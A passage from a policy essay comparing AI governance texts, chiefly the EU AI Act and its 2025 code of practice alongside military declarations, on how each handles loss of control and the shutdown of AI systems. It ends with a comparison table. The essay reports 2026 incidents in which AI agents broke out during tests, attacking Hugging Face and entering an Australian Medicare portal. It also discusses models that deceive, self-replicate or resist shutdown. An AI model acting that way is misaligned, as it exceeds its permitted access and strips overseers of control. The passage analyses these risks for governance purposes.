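
The larger limit is that the Act does not apply to AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Because of the word "exclusively", a company that sells the same recruitment software to banks and to an army has to meet the high-risk rules for that product, but not for a separate version made only for the army. The most dangerous military systems are the least likely to have a civilian version, and so the least likely to be covered.

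#### A code that names loss of control

The Act has separate duties for companies whose general-purpose models are powerful enough to pose what it calls systemic risk. In July 2025 independent experts, working with the European Commission, completed a code of practice for carrying out these duties. The code's safety and security chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks for each such model: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with biological and similar weapons.

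The code describes loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It mentions self-replication, deception and resistance to having goals changed as possible causes. This definition is looser than that of Bengio and colleagues because it covers unreliable control, whereas theirs requires that regaining control be impossible or extremely costly. The looser definition suits prevention, since a developer can test for unreliable shutdown long before a catastrophe.

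Signatories of the code commit to proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. They must assess those risks before and after release. The code does not require a particular kind of off switch, but a company that could not shut down its own model would struggle to argue that the risk of losing the ability to shut it down was acceptable.

The code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. After a serious cybersecurity breach, a company must file its first report within five days of learning that its model was involved. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack a day after confirming that its agents were responsible, but it took nearly four weeks to tell the Australian agency that its agents had entered the Medicare portal. Telling the agency within five days would have been a large improvement,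 but the code requires companies to report to European regulators, not to victims.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, while Meta declined. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they meet their binding duties under the AI Act. The European Commission has enforcement powers that no military text provides. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, and it can ask a company to withdraw a model from the European market.

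The Act still leaves gaps. The duties apply to models that a company puts on the European market. The experimental model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was not intended for release, and its maker could argue that the Act does not cover a purely internal model. That argument would be weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part and which customers use. Each company also writes its own framework and sets its own thresholds for what is acceptable, so the regulator often begins by checking a company against standards the company chose.

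### Bletchley, the Seoul commitments and the Council of Europe

At Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, twenty-eight countries and the EU agreed that substantial risks may arise from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The resulting Bletchley Declaration is the only text on frontier AI from that period signed by both the United States and China. It calls on developers of frontier models to take particular responsibility for testing them, but it does not call for anyone to be able to switch a model off, and it provides no means of checking compliance.

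A second AI summit took place in Seoul in May 2024, four months before the military AI summit there. At the May summit, 27 countries and the EU described severe risks from a model's capability or tendency to "evade human oversight", including through deception or by copying and adapting itself without human permission. Their statement is more specific than the Bletchley Declaration, but China did not join it. Sixteen companies separately made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The strongest was a promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves.

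That promise applies earlier than measure J's example of deactivation, because it can stop a model before it is finished. It is also easier to escape, since a company under commercial pressure may raise its own threshold. The companies agreed to publish how they would carry out the commitments, so outsiders can compare their conduct with what they published. The EU's code later turned much of this into a more detailed scheme overseen by a regulator.

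The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation larger than the EU, opened the first international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. It requires parties to manage the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to assess whether they need a moratorium or ban on uses they judge incompatible with these. A ban would go much further than the ability to deactivate a system, but parties don't have to impose one. The treaty does not mention loss of control. It excludes "matters relating to national defence", a shorter and broader exemption than the EU's. It might therefore not cover even an army's payroll software, and it would be hard to decide what counts as defence when a system has both civilian and military uses.

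### Whether military texts have the remedy and civilian texts the hazard

These texts divide roughly into military ones, which supply the remedy without naming the hazard, and civilian ones, which name the hazard but leave out the military. Measure J and the Bletchley Declaration, both from November 2023, fit this division well.

Other texts tend to include either the hazard in measure J (unintended behavior) or the remedy (deactivation), but there are too many exceptions for this to be a rule. On stopping a system, the texts from the military AI summits in Seoul and A Coruña include neither. The Geneva draft includes a remedy and, in its rule against weapons that alter their own missions, describes part of the hazard.

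Among the civilian texts, the OECD's is like the Declaration in providing a remedy without naming the hazard. It does not mention military use, and so does not exclude it. Article 14 of the EU AI Act has the most concrete remedy of all the texts but also omits the hazard. The EU's code names the hazard, and it reaches further into military use than the Act's exclusion suggests, because the exclusion applies to AI systems, meaning finished applications, while the code covers the models they are built on.

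Suppose a company sells a frontier model in Europe, where a hospital in Lyon uses it to write letters to patients and the French army uses it to summarise intelligence reports. The AI Act does not cover the army's application. But the code covers the model, because the company has put it on the European market, so the company still has to assess whether the model resists shutdown. The army benefits when the company finds and fixes a problem. France has endorsed the Declaration, so measure J covers the army's application.

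Neither measure J nor the code obliges the company to tell the army that a test has gone badly, or the army to tell the company that the model ignored an order to stop. If the company trains a separate general-purpose model only for military customers, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov, the code may not cover it, which could leave measure J as that model's only international safeguard.

### Measure J or the EU code

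The best argument for measure J is that it applies where losing control of AI would probably be most dangerous. Armed forces give AI access to weapons, secret networks and intelligence that people act on within minutes. The binding civilian texts do not cover most of these uses. Measure J covers all of them, from missiles to back-office software, and is addressed to the governments that own the systems and command the people who would have to switch them off. It has been endorsed by 58 states, including the largest military power, while NATO's firmer principle covers only its members.

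Defenders of measure J could add that its wording is flexible for good reason, because requiring a stop button might cause accidents where a sudden stop is dangerous. They could also say that a European code signed by companies is not a norm, if a norm is a standard that states expect one another to meet.

The EU code's supporters have the better answer on loss of control itself. Armies mostly buy frontier models, and the qualities that would make a model hard to control, such as a tendency to deceive or to resist shutdown, come from training. By the time an army can apply measure J, those qualities are already in the product. The code asks the developer to look for them first, by name, and puts a regulator in a position to ask what it found. The breakouts of 2026 happened at companies that had signed the code, during tests, which is the stage that measure J covers least clearly. (They also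 show that signing is no guarantee.)

The objection that the code is not international is partly fair, because only EU member states made the law behind it and it creates no obligations between other countries. But the law binds American and Chinese companies that sell their models in Europe, whereas the Declaration is not legally binding on anyone. A company is also unlikely to train an expensive model a second time, with less care, for the rest of the world, although it could release models elsewhere first or keep them out of Europe.

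On balance, the code is closer than measure J to a loss-of-control norm, because it does better on four of the five questions. It names the hazard, covers the companies where the hazard arises, applies before deployment and includes an outside check. Measure J is more explicit about switching a system off, and it covers the military. The OECD's clause has the broadest reach and firmer wording than measure J on stopping a system, but neither text mentions that the system might resist.

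| Text | Names loss of control? | Ability to stop a system | Systems and actors | Before deployment? | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure J (2023) | No, "failures" and "unintended behavior" | An example of a response | All military AI; 58 states | Yes, in general; the deactivation example is for deployed systems | None |
| Seoul Blueprint (2024) | No | Only "appropriate safeguards" | All military AI; about 60 states | Yes, in general terms | None |
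| A Coruña text (2026) | Not reported | None reported | Military AI; 35 states | Yes, testing and risk assessment | Sharing of information where security allows |
| Geneva draft (December 2025) | In part, through the rule on mission parameters | "Timely" deactivation and/or on-board mechanisms | Lethal autonomous weapons only; 128 parties | Yes, but the final text of 2026 dropped "design and development" | None; internal investigations |
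| General Assembly resolution on military AI (2025) | No | None | Military AI; all UN members | No standard | None |
| OECD AI Principles (2024) | No, "undesired behaviour" | Override, repair and/or decommission | All AI actors, no military exclusion; 47 adherents | Yes | A committee follows implementation |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | No | A "stop" button or similar procedure, required from December 2027 | High-risk civilian systems | Yes, as a design duty | Regulators and fines |
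| EU code of practice (2025) | Yes | No set switch, but loss of the ability to shut down is a risk to control | Developers of the most capable models sold in the EU | Yes | AI Office, with fines under the Act |
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | Nearly, "unintended issues of control" | None | Mainly frontier AI; 28 countries and the EU | Yes, testing | None |
| Seoul company commitments (2024) | Not by name, "severe risks" | A promise not to develop or deploy | Sixteen companies at the start | Yes | Publication by the companies |
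| Council of Europe convention (2024) | No | Parties consider bans or moratoriums | AI that affects rights; national defence excluded | Yes, risk management | Reports by the parties |
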